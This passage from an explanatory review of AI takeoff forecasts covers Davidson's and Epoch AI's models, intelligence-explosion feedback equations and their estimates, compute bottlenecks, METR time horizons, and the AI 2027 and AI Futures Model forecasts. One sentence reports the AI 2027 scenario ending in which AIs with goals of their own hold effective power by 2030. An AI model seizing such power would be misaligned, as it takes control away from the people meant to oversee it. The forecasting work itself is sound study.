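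Davidson listed several factors that his model leaves out. Training data could run short, and collecting more might take years. Automation could also create new kinds of work, in which case AI that could do every task from 2020 still couldn't do everything people are paid for. Progress could also jump, and he put the chance of a substantial jump around the human level at about 6%. After adjusting for such factors by eye, he kept a median of three years but widened the range, with a 10% chance of a takeoff shorter than about four months and a 10% chance of one longer than 20 years.

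These adjustments are reasonable, but they show how much the answer depends on judgement. The model is most useful for showing which disagreements matter. Someone who expects a ten-year takeoff has to assume a very wide gap, severe bottlenecks or much slower growth in computing power, and can say which of these they assume.

### Epoch AI's GATE model

In March 2025 Epoch AI published a successor, *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model), that treats the economics more carefully. It keeps the idea that more effective compute lets AI do more tasks. *GATE* is a simulator in which users choose the assumptions, so it has no single estimate to compare with Davidson's three years.

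The largest change in GATE is that an imaginary planner sets investment, which no longer depends on the world waking up to AI's potential. In each period, the planner divides the economy's output between consumption and investment in chips, research and ordinary equipment, aiming to make people as well off as possible over time. In the basic version, the planner knows the future perfectly and can start building computing capacity years before AI does much work.

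That removes the arbitrary 6% trigger, but real investors lack such foresight and can't capture all the benefits of their research, both of which would tend to make them invest less than the planner does. Epoch AI therefore added two optional settings: one where investors gradually learn how much computation automation requires, and one where they undervalue research that also benefits others.

GATE also makes rapid investment expensive. A new chip factory takes about 1.6 to 2.2 years to build and start production, and suppliers of specialised equipment can't expand quickly. Epoch AI represents these constraints with costs that rise faster than the square of the rate of investment. In an illustrative case with an exponent of 3, tripling the rate of expansion makes each unit of expansion nine times as expensive. The chip stock also loses about 30% of its value each year through failure and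 obsolescence, so part of every year's spending only replaces what was lost. These costs limit how much of a takeoff developers could fit into a few months by spending more.

Developers can partly get around the limit by letting an AI think for longer. Davidson had included a version of this trade-off between training and thinking time, and it brought full automation forward by about five years under his central assumptions. GATE makes the cost explicit. Under one plausible setting, the largest existing model can do a task that calls for ten times as much training as it has had, but at 100 times the usual running cost. AI would then do a hard task at high cost first, and more cheaply once developers had trained a larger model. Extra thinking can make up for a few orders of magnitude of training at most.

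Epoch AI modelled two extremes of how easily workers can change tasks. In one, they move immediately to any task that AI can't do. In the other, they can never change tasks, so the tasks that AI can't do hold back the economy as much as possible. The choice typically has only a modest effect on the path of output growth, so assuming instant reassignment is a less serious flaw in this kind of model than it first appears, at least for output.

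GATE still needs a figure for the gap, but its gap starts where automation begins to rise above today's level instead of at 20%. Its automation curve is a straight line on a logarithmic scale of compute, so if today's level is close to zero, a gap of four orders of magnitude leaves only 3.2 between 20% and 100%. At one order of magnitude a year, takeoff then lasts just over three years instead of four. Like Davidson, Epoch AI leaves out the supply of training data, and users have to choose the size of the gap with no better evidence than he had.

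## How fast AI research can accelerate itself

The supply of chips limits how fast developers can add computing power, but they can improve the software on the chips they already have. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) counts algorithms, training data, code and research procedures as software. If a company finds a way to run its AI on half as many chips, it can put twice as many copies to work on research almost immediately. Better chips usually take years to help, because companies must first design and manufacture them and build data centres to hold them.

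Davidson's Full Takeoff Model tracks chips, software and investment together. Several researchers have studied the narrower question of whether better software alone would make progress faster and faster if AI could already do all AI research and the number of chips stayed fixed. Chan and colleagues call such acceleration a software-driven intelligence explosion if it compresses years of progress into months or less.

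From the start, AI researchers could far outnumber the thousands of people who work at leading AI companies. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10^13 tokens a day (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). On one set of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a person's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the second figure is off by a factor of ten either way. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher would need no more computing power to run than today's models.

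### The feedback equation

Most of these studies use an equation from the economics of innovation. Leaving out a constant, it is

*dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ*

*A* is the quality of AI software, *dA/dt* is how fast it improves, and *E* is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much it helps to have more researchers working at once. If λ is 1, doubling the staff doubles the pace, and if it is lower, some of the extra staff duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of software quality, *A^(−β) · E^λ*. With a fixed staff and a positive β, this rate falls as the software improves, so a company that relies on human researchers has to keep hiring to maintain it.

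Once AI does the research, better software brings its own extra staff. Suppose an improvement halves the computing power that each AI researcher needs. The same chips can then run twice as many, so *E* is proportional to *A*. Other improvements make each AI more capable instead of cheaper. Chan and colleagues assume that these add research labour in the same proportion, though they admit that the assumption is questionable. Replacing *E* with *kA*, where *k* is a constant, gives

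*dA/dt = c · A^(1+λ−β)*

where *c* is *k^λ*. The growth rate is now *c · A^(λ−β)*. It rises as the software improves if λ is larger than β, and falls if λ is smaller. Researchers call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort, or *r*, so progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1.

When research labour grows steadily, the ratio *r* is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of that labour. Each doubling of software quality in turn doubles the AI workforce. If *r* is 1.4, one doubling of the workforce leads to 1.4 more and the process speeds up, while an *r* of 0.6 leads to only 0.6 of a doubling and the process slows down. *r* therefore measures the return on reinvested intelligence that Yudkowsky asked about in 2013.

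*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) calls the result a labour explosion, because in most versions of the model AI researchers become more numerous without becoming more intelligent. Ord thinks this makes the model something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself smarter. (He uses *r* for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, which passes 1 at the same point.)

### Seventeen months to a tenfold speed-up

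Chan and colleagues average estimates for three branches of AI research and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so *r* is about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β) = 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long as the last.

They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, which is roughly how often better software now doubles what developers get from each unit of training computation. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, software quality has to double log₂(10) / 0.39 times, or about 8.5 times. They round this up to nine doublings, which take

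*4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months*

By then the software is about 500 times better than at the start, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

The same equation also describes slowing growth. If β stays at 1.01 but λ falls to 0.62, *r* is about 0.61 and λ − β is −0.39, so each doubling takes 31% longer than the last.

| Doubling of software quality | Length if *r* = 1.39 | Total time | Length if *r* = 0.61 | Total time |
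|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 3rd | 2.6 months | 10.5 months | 7.7 months | 18 months |
| 5th | 1.5 months | 14 months | 13 months | 3.5 years |
| 7th | 26 days | 16 months | 23 months | 6.8 years |
| 9th | 15 days | 17 months | 3.3 years | 12.5 years |

In the fading case, AI never stops improving, but after nine doublings it improves at less than a tenth of its original rate.

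The figure of 17 months depends on the length of the first doubling as well as on *r*, because every later doubling scales with the first. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use an older estimate in which software efficiency triples each year. The first doubling then takes 7.6 months and the tenfold speed-up 29 months. The schedule could also be shorter, because Chan and colleagues start their calculation at today's pace, and millions of AI researchers would presumably speed up research as soon as they started work. If these AI researchers tripled the pace immediately, the nine doublings would take less than six months.

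The value of λ also matters, even if *r* stays the same. When λ is 1.40, doubling the staff makes research 2.6 times as fast. Ord and most other modellers don't allow values above 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 1 and *r* is still 1.39, β is 0.72, each doubling takes 82% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months.

### How well anyone knows *r*

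The values of λ and β come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. They compared the growth of research effort with the growth of software efficiency in computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which AI learns by trial and error) and language models. They had no direct measure of research effort, so they used the number of published papers in each field.

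Their central estimate of *r* is 1.26 for computer vision (90% interval 0.73 to 2.09) and 1.89 for language models (1.07 to 3.21). For reinforcement learning, the 90% interval is 0.38 to 2.71. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that their data are weak. Ideas move between fields, so a count of papers on language leaves out some of the work behind better language models. The Transformer, the design behind most of these models, connects its layers in a way that draws heavily on computer vision research. If the omitted research grew more slowly than the research they counted, the true *r* is higher than their estimate. They also had only an average rate of software progress for each field, so they had to assume the rate was constant.

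They tried a second method with figures for OpenAI since late 2022. Each year, its spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency in language models roughly tripled. If computing power counts for two-thirds of research input and staff for one-third, these figures imply an *r* of about 0.96, which is on the opposite side of the threshold from the first method's estimate, though both methods are reasonable.

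Another bias probably makes most estimates too high. Training runs grew enormously over the period, and some improvements help much more in large runs, so measured software progress may partly reflect growth in computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites an experiment by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older language models with and without particular innovations. They could account for a roughly 6,900-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, but all but a factor of 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. With a fixed stock of chips, AI researchers might find far fewer such gains.

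Chan and colleagues also list reasons why *r* could be higher. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, such as teaching it to use tools. A more capable AI may also contribute more than the equation implies, since one genius might do work that no number of mediocre researchers could.

Whatever its value today, *r* must eventually fall below 1, because no program can become infinitely efficient. Davidson now works at the research group Forethought. In its *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), he and Tom Houlden estimate that software could still improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after AI takes over the research, which they equate with 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace. The nine doublings in Chan and colleagues' example cover fewer than three orders of magnitude, well below this estimated ceiling.

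### Why the length of each round matters

The equation contains no delays. In Chan and colleagues' example, all the doublings after the ninth would together take less than two months, and software quality would reach infinity about 19 months after the start. Nobody in the field expects that to happen, and Ord shows which assumption produces this result.

He replaces smooth growth with separate rounds, in which AI improves its software, developers put the better AI to work, and the next round begins. The length of a round is the generation time, which also set the pace of Fermi's reactor. Ord proves that capability can reach infinity by a fixed date only if two conditions hold:

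- The generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period.
- The improvements from all the rounds add up without limit.

The old runaway model meets the first condition because its steps of 18, 9, 4.5 months and so on add up to three years. If the *n*th round instead takes 3/*n* months, the rounds (3, 1.5, 1, 0.75 months and so on) also shrink towards zero, but so slowly that their total length grows without limit.

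Even very large improvements can't make up for rounds that shorten too slowly. Ord imagines an AI whose capability *A* is multiplied by 2^*A* in every round, while the generation time falls as 1/*n*, where *n* is the round number. Its capability never reaches infinity in finite time. If the generation time falls slightly faster, as 1/*n*^1.01, even tiny gains that diminish as 1/*n* are enough to reach infinity in finite time.

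A lower limit on the generation time therefore rules out infinite growth and sets a minimum length for the takeoff. If each round takes at least three months, six rounds take at least eighteen months. But the limit doesn't cap how much each round improves the software. Six rounds make it 1.8 times better if each improves it by 10%, 64 times better if each doubles its quality, and a million times better if each improves it tenfold. Ord warns that large jumps between models would deprive society of the chance to learn from the harm done by intermediate ones.

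In Chan and colleagues' example, progress becomes ten times faster after about 17 months. It would take about 27 months if the AI doing the research improved only when a new model arrived, once every three months, and everything else stayed the same. Each new model would bring a larger gain than the last, so growth would still accelerate, but without the sudden rush at the end.

Ord thinks there is very likely some lower limit on how long each round of improvement takes. A loop that develops new ways to make chips can take decades, and one that improves a model's initial training takes months. An AI might need only seconds to redesign its scaffold, the program around a model that gives it tools and instructions. But the fastest loops improve only a small part of the system, and Ord expects each of them to run out of gains unless the rest improves too. If there is a lower limit and each round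 multiplies capability by a constant factor, growth accelerates while the rounds get shorter, becomes a faster exponential once they reach the limit, and finally levels off.

A steady exponential could still be dangerous. If AI made research ten times faster and the speed-up then stopped growing, the world would get a decade of progress every year. Ord also shows that outsiders could not tell from a few months of data which path AI was on. Growth of 10%, 20% and 30% in three successive months could be the start of a curve that reaches infinity or of one that never does.

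### Retraining and other delays

Training is the most obvious source of delay, because the longest runs can now take three months or more. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have made training runs and experiments more efficient, so both could keep getting faster. Developers can also repeatedly improve an existing model without training a new one from scratch.

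This reply is correct but incomplete, because developers can't use the same efficiency gain both to shorten training and to improve the model. After nine doublings of training efficiency, a 90-day run could finish in about four hours, but the new model would have no more effective training than the old one. If developers used half of the doublings to shorten the run and half to improve the model, the run would take four days and the model would have about 23 times as much effective training. So retraining slows each round but doesn't prevent acceleration. Ord expects training time to reach a minimum eventually, but nobody knows whether that minimum is days or months.

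Other research steps have to happen in sequence. Ho and Whitfill point out that the standard equation allows unlimited progress in five minutes if the workforce is large enough, but even infinitely many excellent researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish. In a July 2026 report that appears on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, Phil Trammell adds that progress could be slow even with every task automated if millions of AI researchers were bad at dividing up their work, coordinating it and combining the results.

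Such delays could stretch a takeoff from days to months. The acceleration would stop altogether only if something pushed *r* below 1 or prevented extra AI labour from helping.

### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If the number of chips is fixed, a larger AI workforce may run out of experiments it can run. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to measure how far labour can replace computing power.

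Whitfill and Wu measured how easily labour can replace computing power using the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, a company will use about σ% more computing power per employee. When σ is above 1, extra labour can make up for missing computing power, and software progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, as before. When σ is below 1, the fixed stock of chips caps research. Progress could then accelerate indefinitely only if β were negative, so that ideas got easier to find as the software improved, which they consider fairly implausible.

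They collected data on staff, wages and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They then estimated σ in two ways:

| What researchers need | Estimate of σ | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of any kind | 2.58 | Labour can replace computing power, so an explosion is possible. |
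| Experiments close in size to the largest training runs | −0.10, effectively zero | Extra labour without extra experiments achieves nothing. |

The results differ because computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, while the largest models grew so fast that an experiment at their scale became more expensive. If small experiments reliably predict what will work in large models, the first estimate is the relevant one.

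The data can't settle which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research computing, so they assumed that it was always one-third of the computing power used for training. This assumption kept the number of large experiments a company could run constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if that number actually changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. The first estimate is also fragile, because it fell to 0.89, just below the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices differently.

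Other evidence is mixed. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones. But *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that the algorithms that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and test.

The ceiling on research speed could still be high. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* models the strength of the bottleneck with a number ρ, equal to (σ − 1)/σ. If labour and computing power have equal weight, unlimited AI labour speeds up research by a factor of 0.5^(1/ρ). This factor is about 30 when ρ is −0.2 (a σ of 0.83), but only 2 when the bottleneck is stronger and ρ is −1.

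A thirtyfold speed-up would produce a burst of progress even if it couldn't last. Suppose AI labour speeds up research to that ceiling at once, so that the first doubling of software quality takes four or five days instead of 4.5 months. More AI labour then no longer helps, and with Chan and colleagues' value for β, each doubling takes about twice as long as the one before. The first five doublings still take less than five months in total, compared with 22.5 months at today's pace. The sixth takes nearly five months by itself, so progress is by then slower than today, and a bottleneck this strong would have stopped a runaway process.

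Davidson later came to think the bottleneck was weaker than this, at least for raw computing power. Replying to a comment on his essay, he accepted that the ratio of labour to computing power had already varied by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit. He was less sure this argument held if researchers need to run experiments on models close in size to the largest ones.

Ho and Whitfill also consider a middle case, in which σ is exactly 1. Extra labour then always helps, but because computing power makes up two-thirds of research input, the relevant value of *r* is only a third as large, and all their central estimates of it fall below 1. The need for experiments seems the obstacle most likely to stop software progress from accelerating, though the evidence for it is thin.

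### The tasks that AI can't do

The calculations so far assume that AI can do every part of AI research. If people still have to do some tasks, those tasks may become weak links like the ones Jones and Tonetti found in the wider economy.

Tadepalli gives a formula for how much they limit research, a more general form of the one in Davidson's model. If AI does a share *f* of research tasks and has unlimited computing power, research speeds up by at most

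*(1 / (1 − f))^(1/(1−σ))*

where σ now measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. If it can't make up for it at all, σ is zero, and automating 90% of tasks makes research at most ten times faster. With a σ of 0.61, which Tadepalli takes from Epoch AI's GATE model, the limit is about 370 times. Either would be a drastic change, but research can't keep accelerating unless AI also keeps taking over the tasks that remain.

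Cunningham and colleagues describe how progress could speed up for a while and then stall. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the computing needed for that process to zero, the total only halves. Similarly, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. The researchers expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making a program run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model. Progress could therefore come in spurts, with pauses until AI learns to help with whatever work is holding progress back.

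Cunningham and colleagues also work out how strong the feedback must be while people still do part of the research. They measure AI progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one score. By their central estimate, each point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. Even a generous reading of engineers' own reports suggests that each point has added only about 9% since early 2025. Cunningham's team thinks this effect is growing, so the feedback could become strong enough before AI can do all the research.

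Training data could also limit the acceleration. Chan and colleagues note that the supply of internet text will soon grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress. But in mathematics and programming, AI can generate its own attempts and learn from checking them. AI research shares some of this advantage, because an AI can test a change and see whether it helped, while biology needs slower and more expensive experiments. AI might therefore improve very quickly at AI research and much more slowly elsewhere, which would delay broad superintelligence without slowing the feedback loop in AI research.

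### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

In the standard equation, enough copies of a weak AI can replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that, by the same logic, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His own model separates efficiency, the amount of work AI does per unit of computing power, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all.

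For progress to keep accelerating, AI has to get cheaper to run and learn new tasks, and both have to happen quickly enough. If AI only gets cheaper, companies can run more copies, but people still have to do the other tasks, which limits the pace of research. If AI only learns new tasks, the same chips have to be split among more tasks. Each kind of improvement has its own version of *r*, and the lower of the two determines whether progress accelerates in the long run.

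Tadepalli estimates the return on efficiency by dividing the annual growth of software efficiency (0.92 in natural logarithms, or about 2.5-fold) by the annual growth of research staff (0.86, or about 2.4-fold). The result is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes at a set success rate. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that the time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. He estimates from human completion times on 96 of METR's test tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work. He puts the return on capability at 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The estimate relies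 heavily on METR's tasks being representative of AI research, and messy problems without a clear solution may be much more common in a real laboratory.

When Tadepalli ran the model many times with randomly chosen inputs, both returns were above 1 in 49% of cases. He stresses that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the input ranges he chose and the model leaves out computing power for experiments. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of cases, which is a more robust result. The speed at which AI gets cheaper to run accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together.

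A return of 1.07 would barely count as an explosion. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, with the same first doubling and λ set to 1, progress would take about seven and a half years to become ten times faster. Software quality would first have to double about 51 times, an improvement of some 15 orders of magnitude, close to the upper end of Forethought's estimate of what is possible. An *r* of 1.07 therefore differs greatly in practice from one of 1.39, even though both are above the threshold and the data are consistent with either.

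### If software alone falls short

Software feedback that is too weak to sustain itself could still be part of a larger loop, like the one in the Full Takeoff Model, in which better AI also brings in money for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strengths of these loops add up. If software feedback has 70% of the strength needed for acceleration and the loop through revenue and chips has 40%, the total is 110%, so progress can accelerate even though neither loop would be enough alone.

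Davidson and the economists Basil Halperin, Tom Houlden and Anton Korinek worked out the general theory in a July 2026 paper. According to Chan and colleagues, the paper shows that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle overcome the weak links. Chan and colleagues add that nobody has good evidence about which tasks will be hard to automate or how much they would slow progress.

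Chip production would slow a takeoff of this kind. AI might design a better chip in days, but factories would still have to make it, and in Epoch AI's GATE model a new chip factory takes about two years to build and start up. Companies could shorten the delay by converting existing factories or buying chips that would otherwise have gone to other customers. If they depended on new factories, though, even a few rounds of designing and making better chips would take several years.

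## Forecasts of AI agents automating AI research

An equation for research feedback can give the length of a takeoff, but it doesn't describe the events people would notice from month to month. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo instead wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a fictional history that covers 2022 to 2026 year by year and stops before any takeoff begins. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, considers that it held up well, but Kokotajlo now directs the nonprofit, so its assessment is hardly neutral. AI propaganda, one of the scenario's themes, has so far been less effective than feared.

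When Davidson wrote his report, forecasters had few ways to measure progress toward automated research. His takeoff starts when AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, a share that nobody measures. After 2022, companies turned language models into agents, programs that carry out tasks with many steps, such as finding and fixing a bug. Researchers can time how long a person needs for the tasks an agent completes, or ask engineers how much faster they work with one. Forecasters could therefore define milestones by which work an AI company would still need its staff to do, and estimate when AI would reach them. Estimates of when AI will automate coding concern timelines. Takeoff is the period of months from then to superintelligence, and forecasters have much less evidence about it.

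### METR's time horizon

METR published its time horizon measure for AI agents in March 2025. Its staff collected software tasks and timed skilled people on them, or estimated the time when they had no measurement. They gave the same tasks to AI agents, which nearly always succeed at tasks that take a person under a minute and fail more often as tasks get longer. METR fits an S-shaped curve to each agent's results, and the agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. In episode 50 of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety, host Daniel Filan put the latest figure at about 14 hours. An agent with that horizon succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person 14 hours, however long the agent itself takes.

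Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of the horizon at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. To turn this trend into a date, a forecaster has to pick the horizon at which AI could take over coding and decide whether the doublings will keep their length. This illustration starts from 14 hours and counts 2,000 hours as a working year:

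| Assumed trend | Time to a horizon of one working year | Time to ten working years |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 210 days | 4.1 years | 6.0 years |
| Doubles every 135 days | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| First doubling takes 135 days, each later one 10% less | 2.0 years | 2.5 years |

Under the last assumption, the horizon becomes infinite after 3.7 years, as in the simple runaway model. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, Filan's guest, expects something similar. He argues that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of every length, so its horizon must become infinite, which cannot happen through steady doubling. He also thinks that going from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one minute to five. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither establishes the year in which the horizon will rise sharply.

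The measure also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's tasks, the horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, and two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random from an AI company's internal work. Filan, who worked at METR when he recorded the episode, pointed out that the human times come only from people who succeeded, so a task that one person in 10,000 can do in an hour counts as a one-hour task.

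By early 2026 the best agents could do nearly every task in METR's set, so the newest measurements were the least informative. *hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that Cotra's January forecast of the 2026 horizon looked too conservative by early March.

### The takeoff in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April, describes in short steps how a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates AI research. In early 2026, AI makes OpenBrain's software research 1.5 times as fast as it would be with people alone. OpenBrain has nearly automated coding by early 2027 and builds superintelligence within about a year. AI-run factories and robots follow in 2028, and in one of the two endings, AIs with goals of their own hold effective power by 2030.

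The title of *AI 2027* caused lasting confusion about the start date. The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were later. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when they began, but *Introducing AI 2027* reported at the launch that it had moved to 2028. When the group published longer timelines that winter, several newspapers exaggerated the change by comparing the new medians with the old most likely year. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrects this error.

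A separate forecast supported the takeoff, and it gave each milestone a speed-up over what the same company's researchers could do without AI:

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Speed-up of AI software research |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Match the company's programmers if each had 30 copies, all working 30 times faster | 5-fold |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Also match the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments | 25-fold |
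| Superintelligent AI researcher | Do AI research far better than the best human | 250-fold |
| Superintelligence | Do virtually every cognitive task far better than the best human | 2,000-fold |

For each gap, the forecasters estimated how many years the company's human researchers would need to reach the next milestone without AI help or additional chips, then divided that by the speed-up from AI. In the AXRP interview, Lifland recalled a rough figure of three years of human work for the step from superhuman coder to SAR. At five times human speed, that work would take about seven months.

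Later steps can be much harder and still take less time if research speeds up enough. A decade of human work takes under five months at a 25-fold speed-up and about two weeks at a 250-fold one, so a forecast can include decades of research in a single year.

The forecasts of months therefore come from dividing an uncertain number of years, the time humans would need without AI help, by an uncertain speed-up. If the first step needed nine years of human work and the superhuman coder sped up research only 2.5-fold, it would take 3.6 years. Surveys gave the speed-ups some support by asking AI researchers how much better the best of them were than the typical one, and how much a shortage of computing power would slow them down. Lifland called the estimates of human-only years the weakest part of the method, because it is hard even to know how to ask about them. These estimates began as Kokotajlo's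 ideas, which Lifland extrapolated to the later milestones.

Lifland expects takeoffs that start sooner to tend to be shorter. If developers automate coding soon, they will have needed little extra computing power and few new algorithms, so the remaining steps probably won't need much of either. Davidson's simulations had shown a similar link.

### What critics found

Some forecasters disagreed from the beginning. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that contributed to the timeline forecast behind *AI 2027*, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the AI Futures Project expected.

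Others examined the timeline model. Peter Johnson, a reader, raised points that led Lifland to find mistakes in it. A pseudonymous blogger wrote a long critique attacking both the equations and the value of making such forecasts at all. Lifland accepted some of the technical points and changed the model, but he disagreed that the forecasts had little value.

The most important error in the old timeline model was that it did not account for research getting harder as the easy ideas run out. It assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research before the takeoff, software would improve twice as fast as it had before. But if the next improvement also takes twice as much work to find, software improves no faster than it did. The model therefore predicted superhuman coders too early. The takeoff forecast avoided this mistake because it compared AI with human researchers facing the same problems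 at the same moment.

Filan objected more broadly that someone with different intuitions could choose a curve that fits METR's data equally well but becomes infinite in 2045, and asked Lifland why 2027 was preferable. Lifland agreed that the forecast depended on intuition, and said this was unavoidable until people found a trend and agreed on how to extend it. In the first version, he had made each doubling 10% shorter than the last because that seemed roughly reasonable. The objection seems right about the start date, and it applies even more strongly to the takeoff, because there was no trend to fit.

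### The AI Futures Model in three stages

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both forecasts with a single simulation, the AI Futures Model. It separates coding from *research taste*, the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results.

**Automating coding.** This stage ends when AI reaches the level of an Automated Coder (AC), at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AC is a lower bar than the superhuman coder because it only has to replace the company's existing engineers. The original version estimated the effective compute that AC requires by extrapolating METR's time horizon. It tied the horizon to effective compute rather than calendar time, so progress slows if companies run short of chips or recruits and speeds up as AI does more of the research.

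**Automating research taste.** The next stage runs from AC to SAR, when AI can replace the human researchers as well. Even when code is abundant, a company has a limited number of chips for experiments. Lifland recalled that in the model, unlimited coding labour would speed up research only about 15-fold if taste and chips stayed the same. The length of this stage depends on how good AI's research taste is when AC arrives and how quickly it improves.

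**The intelligence explosion.** After SAR, better software improves AI's taste, better taste gets more out of each experiment, and the results improve the software again. Lifland describes the loop with two numbers:

- *m* is how many orders of magnitude of research effort the better taste adds when software efficiency rises by one order of magnitude.
- *β* is how many orders of magnitude of accumulated research it takes to raise software efficiency by one.

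If *m* is larger than *β*, taste alone makes each round of progress faster than the last, even with a fixed stock of chips. The ratio *m*/*β* has the same role as *r* in the standard feedback equation. The AI Futures Project estimated *β* by running the simulation over the recent history of AI. It based *m* on how much more the best researchers at AI companies get out of an experiment than typical ones do, and on how quickly AI advances through that human range.

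Nobody has measured that climb well. Kokotajlo's central estimate for its slope is 3, while Lifland raised his from 2.1 to 2.3 in August 2026. The AI Futures Project says this difference is the main reason the two men expect takeoffs of different lengths.

The simulation also tracks when AI's abilities outside research reach two more milestones. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the best human specialists at nearly every cognitive task. Superintelligence is better than the best humans by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. The authors call the conversion from research ability to general ability very rough.

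Some simulations go from SAR to superintelligence in months. In others, the explosion dies out before reaching superintelligence, which then requires more chips. With Lifland's inputs in December 2025, takeoff from AC to superintelligence took less than a year in 26% of simulations and less than three years in 43%. He raised these figures to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy. Kokotajlo trusted the model less on how long takeoff would last than on when it would start.

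Correcting the old error delayed the predicted start of the takeoff by about three to five years. Lifland's median became 2032 for AC and 2035 for TED-AI. His median for the length of the takeoff from AC to TED-AI was about 1.25 years, shorter than the three-year gap between those dates.

Subtracting the median date for AC from the median date for superintelligence doesn't give the median length of the takeoff, because both the wait for AC and the takeoff have long tails. Suppose AC is equally likely to take one, five or thirty years, and the takeoff is equally likely to take six months, one year or ten years. The median wait for AC is five years and the median takeoff is one year, but the median total is eleven years, so subtraction would suggest a takeoff of six years. In early 2026 Lifland put the median time from AC to superintelligence at two years, with roughly a one-in-five chance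 of more than ten.

### From coding uplift to a start date

In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The time horizons METR measured for new models had stayed on their fast recent trend, and both men shortened their estimates of the doubling time. Kokotajlo also reduced the length of the tasks he required AI to complete 80% of the time, from those that take a person three years to those that take one.

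By summer they wanted something better than the horizon to extrapolate. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, turned to coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they subtract 1 and assume that the remainder grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were:

- a present uplift of 2
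- an uplift of 20 when AC arrives
- a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one

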